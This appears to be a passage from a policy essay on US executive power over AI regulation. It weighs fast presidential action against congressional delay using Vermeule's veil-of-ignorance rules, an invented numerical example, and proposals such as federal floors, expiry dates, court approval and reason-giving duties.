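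Adam Thierer of R Street has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that anyone who wants to stop them should first show that serious harm is likely. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), he called the pacing problem "the great equalizer" because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. He sees the gap between technology and regulation as useful pressure on rules that deserve to go, while others think officials should hurry to close it. The optimism behind this view is based on history. A book passage published by the Mercatus Center argues that new tools have repeatedly raised human well-being, though it concedes that pessimists have some legitimate concerns.

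*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a similar position on AI. It finds that inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. The resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace old legal principles with specialised rules that break easily. It favours the general tools that the common law already provides, such as liability for carelessness.

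There is a good argument for letting presidents remove rules quickly. Someone injured by an AI product can complain to a legislator or a newspaper, but the people who would have been helped by a product that a rule kept off the market never find out. Politicians therefore hear more about injuries from products and may regulate too much. A rule that seemed cautious when they wrote it can stay in force for decades because nobody finds time to repeal it. If law usually lags in this way, a president who removes AI rules in a day is using speed for the right purpose, and the 2025 orders are the best examples available.

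A supporter of this view does not assume that a fast president will tighten oversight, but does assume that the president will loosen the rules when they are too strict and won't tighten them unnecessarily. Thierer's own reaction to the 2026 framework suggests how quickly that assumption can fail, since he expected the framework to become more burdensome than Biden's policy.

### The reasons Trump gave

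If the 2025 orders were meant to bring outdated rules into line with the technology, one would expect Trump to have explained what had changed. His administration gave these reasons for its main actions:

| Action | Main reasons given | Technical change cited |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025: revocation of the 2023 order | None about AI | None |
| January 23, 2025: review of actions under it | Barriers to innovation, ideological bias, American dominance | None |
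| August 2025: renewal of the Campbell order | Grid reserves, plant closures, data centre demand | Fast growth in AI's use of electricity |
| December 2025: order against state AI laws | Differing state rules, compliance costs, ideological bias | None |
| June 2, 2026: access to frontier models | New national security concerns | More advanced AI models |
| June 12, 2026: Fable 5 directive | National security | A reported jailbreak of one model, described only verbally |

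None of the three 2025 orders on AI rules identified a technical development that had made those rules outdated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise says the federal government opposes state laws on frontier AI because it is concerned about overregulation and its chilling effects.

Trump had one technical argument for revoking the reporting duty, but it better supported changing the duty's computing threshold. DeepSeek's cheaply trained model, which appeared in the same month as the revocation, suggested that the threshold was becoming a worse guide to what a model could do. In Bennett Moses's terms, cheaper training made the rule cover too little. The natural remedy was a different threshold, which the Commerce Department could have set. Ending the reports reduced coverage further.

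Colorado's law fits the theory of outdated rules no better, because technology could hardly have overtaken a law that had not taken effect. If it covered too much, it did so from the day the governor signed it. Bennett Moses distinguishes a rule that was badly aimed from the start, for which one can blame the people who wrote it, from a rule overtaken by an unforeseen technical change, where one can blame them only for reacting slowly.

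The orders could still be right, since a rule can be too strict for reasons unrelated to the pace of technology, and Trump may have been correct that fifty sets of requirements would burden small companies. But then the pacing problem doesn't justify acting without Congress, and his supporters need another reason why the matter could not wait. They have a fair one in Colorado's case, because companies would have had to spend money on compliance well before the law took effect. It is hard to find one for the reporting duty, which affected only a few very large developers.

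*Law Proofing the Future* does not fully support the 2025 orders either. Much of the general law it prefers is state law, and its warning about hasty, specialised rules also applies to rules from federal agencies, such as the FTC's proposed theory of "truthful outputs".

### Choosing before knowing who will hold the power

People's views of executive power often depend on who is president. One way to correct for this is to ask whether they would grant the power without knowing who would hold it. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar test, the "veil of ignorance", to choose principles of justice. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, looks for real legal rules that have the same effect by leaving officials uncertain about who will gain from their decisions. A simple example is a rule requiring stock market regulators to put their own shares in a blind trust.

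Vermeule describes four ways to create this uncertainty:

- **Prospectivity:** a law applies only to future conduct, so legislators cannot pick out people who have already acted.
- **Generality:** a law covers a whole class of people. Vermeule's example of what this prevents is a law imposing death on "anyone named Vermeule" who steals.
- **Durability:** a decision lasts long enough that it may one day hurt the side that made it.
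- **Delay:** a decision takes effect later, when its makers' interests are harder to predict. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, members of Congress cannot receive a pay rise until after the next House election.

The executive actions on AI had few of these features. The Fable 5 directive named one company's products and took effect that evening, so officials knew whom it would hurt. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order also took effect immediately, and his successor can issue a new order just as easily. Trump therefore had little reason to consider how the change would look under a president he disliked.

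According to Vermeule, the Constitution in general roughly follows this pattern, putting many more veil rules on Congress than on the president. He attributes the difference to the founders' fear that legislatures would do too much and executives too little. People act more when they can see what they stand to gain, so veil rules, which hide that information, make an institution less active. The founders could accept a less active Congress, but they wanted an energetic president, which meant that more of a president's decisions would serve the president's own interests. Vermeule offers this as an interpretation of the existing Constitution and does not claim that a new one should copy it.

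He also explains why veils are hard to use when the world changes quickly. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, legislators would be impartial, but people would live under rules based on ten-year-old knowledge, which would be absurd for AI.

Durability has a different weakness because officials care more about the next two years than the distant future and expect their opponents to find a way around any precedent. A president might decline to stretch an emergency statute in the hope that the next president will do the same, but has no assurance of it. Vermeule compares that kind of restraint to "unilateral disarmament".

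The veil is therefore more useful when Congress and voters apply it to themselves as they decide which powers to grant. Someone who approved of Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 would have to imagine a president using the same Act to demand AI companies' records for a worse purpose. A supporter of Trump's campaign against state laws would have to imagine a later president overriding a state law that protects developers from lawsuits. Whether either person should still want the power depends on how likely the bad cases are and how much damage they would do.

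### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented to make the choice clearer. Suppose a new AI product would do one unit of harm a year if nobody regulated it. State laws prevent 40 per cent of that harm, and Congress will pass a law preventing all of it after three years. There is a 50 per cent chance that the next president will tighten the rules enough to prevent all the harm immediately. Otherwise, the president will want the rules as loose as possible.

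If the president has no power to act, the state laws fail to prevent 0.6 units of harm each year, or 1.8 units over three years.

If the president may only add protection, the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 1.8, because a president who prefers loose rules cannot weaken the state laws. The expected harm is 0.9.

If the president may also remove the states' protection, the harm is equally likely to be zero or the full 3 units, so the expected harm is 1.5. That is still less than 1.8, so in this example even a power the president might misuse is better than waiting for Congress.

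The result depends on the probability *p* of a president who tightens. With the full power, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 1.8 only if *p* is greater than 0.4. This threshold equals the share of the harm that state laws prevent, because a president who can remove those laws puts that share at risk. The more harm state laws already prevent, the higher *p* must be for the full power to reduce expected harm. If they prevented 70 per cent of the harm, *p* would have to exceed 0.7.

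The length of the delay doesn't change this threshold. If Congress took six years instead of three, every total would double and the threshold would still be 0.4. A slower Congress increases both what the country gains from a president who adds protection and what it loses from one who removes it. This is awkward for an argument that starts from the slowness of Congress, because a longer delay gives no extra reason to believe a power to remove protection is better than no power at all.

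Now suppose that the product is harmless and the rules do the damage, for instance by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. Full regulation would cost one unit a year, state laws already impose 40 per cent of that cost, and Congress will remove it all after three years. The president is as likely as before to tighten. The results for the two situations are:

| President's power | Expected harm if there is too little protection | Expected harm if the rules are too strict |
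|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| May only add protection | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| May add or remove protection | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A power only to add protection goes from the best option to the worst if the greater concern is too much protection. A president could use it to add strict rules on top of state laws, but not to remove excessive ones. Anyone who proposes such a power is therefore assuming that too little protection is the more likely or more serious mistake.

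If it is unclear which situation applies, each is equally likely, and the president's preferences are unrelated to which one is real, then all three arrangements have the same expected harm of 1.5. Fast action gains nothing on average because the president is right half the time and wrong half the time.

If a president picks the right direction 70 per cent of the time, expected harm falls to 0.9 with the full power and to 1.14 with the power only to add. If the president is right 30 per cent of the time, it rises to 2.1 and 1.86 respectively. In this version of the example, the power's whole value comes from the president's judgement, and the missing premise presupposes that this judgement is good.

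Real choices are less symmetrical. A catastrophe may be impossible to undo, while Congress can repeal a bad rule, which favours a power to add protection. But strict rules can also outlast their purpose, as the radio example suggests, and this is a reason to allow the president to remove them. The example also gives the president a power over state laws that Trump has not had in practice, since no state AI law has lapsed because of his December order alone. American presidents can add some protection when a statute allows it and remove protection that depends on an earlier order, but they generally need Congress to remove a state's protection. That arrangement falls between the second and third rows of the table.

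### Federal minimums that leave state laws in place

Congress could write minimum AI standards into a statute and let states set stricter ones, which would reduce the damage if a president loosened oversight. A president could not revoke the statutory standards by order, and the stricter state laws would remain if federal officials lost interest.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for a "strong floor" of this kind. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. Two House proposals followed on November 19. Lori Trahan called for "floor preemption", reversing her earlier agreement to restrict state laws on frontier AI. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published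 an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

That outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and his co-authors call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

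The drawback of federal minimum standards is that companies would still face different rules in different states, as well as the federal ones. The standards also can't loosen a state law that is too strict, a weakness they share with the power to add protection in the example. And as Londono pointed out, the president can veto any such bill.

Bullock suggested a different bargain in July, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte's first draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. He thought the draft went much too far, but he would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only if it sets strong federal rules on the same subjects. He argued that the federal government can do this work better. Illinois's law, for instance, requires audits that meet "best practices" but gives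 no agency explicit power to define them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient unless a regulator can license them and set rules on conflicts of interest.

One-to-one preemption would give companies a single set of rules, but protection would then depend entirely on a department that answers to the president. Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has been sceptical of concerns about AI safety, and in 2025 Commerce used a press release to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. If it stopped enforcing AI audit requirements in the same way after Congress had preempted the Illinois law, no state audit requirement would remain.

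The details of a statute can also make oversight easier to loosen than to tighten. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes the July version, says that a new under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but it mentions no power to lower them. The official could therefore release companies from the law as the technology changed but could not extend it to a developer that had learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, which is the problem DeepSeek raised.

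### Expiry dates

Congress can also make executive actions expire unless renewed. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The Fable 5 directive had no comparable limit that Anthropic could rely on.

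Officials can get around an expiry date by renewing the order, as Energy Secretary Wright has done with the 90-day orders that have kept the Campbell plant open for well over a year. An expiry date restrains officials only if renewal requires new evidence or someone else's agreement.

Expiry can also harm the people an order protects, because a safeguard may lapse when officials are busy or Congress is deadlocked, even though the danger remains. Temporary preemption can cause problems too. The June House draft would have restricted state laws for three years, after which companies could have faced the old state requirements again, perhaps after dismantling the systems they used to comply with them. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the article in which Obernolte and Trahan introduced that draft, argues that AI rules must be durable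 enough to survive changes of administration. Making the rules temporary conflicts with that aim. A statute might reasonably make developers' duties permanent and emergency orders short-lived.

### Approval by a court

A judge could check that an emergency exists before an order takes effect. This would have worked in the Campbell case, where the plant's closing date had been public for years and nothing prevented an earlier hearing. It would work poorly for a fast-spreading software flaw. If officials had been right about Fable 5, even a week's delay could have let attackers do serious damage, and few judges could evaluate a jailbreak on short notice.

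Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the check comes after an order is issued, when the developer could seek a hearing and court review. This lets the government act quickly, but the developer has to bring the challenge. A company that depends on the government's goodwill, or a smaller one that cannot afford the lawyers, may accept a bad order.

Congress could instead let officials act first and require them to seek a judge's approval within days. It already does this for emergency wiretaps in intelligence cases. The attorney general can authorise one immediately but must apply to a special court within a week. For AI models, judges would need a definite standard to apply. One possibility is the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a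 single incident.

All these procedures cover orders that restrict a model. None of them would have slowed the January 2025 revocation, because an administration can stop asking companies for reports without a judge's permission.

### Reasons tied to evidence

A duty to give reasons can apply whether a president tightens or loosens the rules. Agencies already have this duty under *State Farm*, but presidents do not.

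Congress can attach conditions to powers it grants by statute, including those under the Defense Production Act and export control laws, though it may not be able to make a president justify every change to an order that rests on the president's own authority. It could require anyone who uses these statutory powers to create an AI safeguard, or who ends a safeguard created under them, to publish a statement of the danger or burden at issue, the evidence for it, and what has changed since the last decision. Bennett Moses's categories would be useful here, because officials using them would have to say whether a rule had become obsolete, covered too much, or was a bad idea from the start.

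Such a duty would have changed some of these cases more than others. In January 2025, the White House would have had to explain why the government no longer needed developers' test results on biological weapons. In June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to put its evidence about Fable 5 in writing, though it could have shown details of the jailbreak only to Anthropic and congressional committees.

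The main drawback is delay, and lawyers would spend some of the extra time writing explanations with little content. Companies and states would also sue over the quality of the reasons, as they do with agency rules. A court might then keep a bad rule in place for years because an official had defended its repeal poorly. That risk is greatest for Thierer's side, which wants to remove more rules. But his side would also benefit, because a future president who wanted to restrict AI quickly would have to show evidence first.
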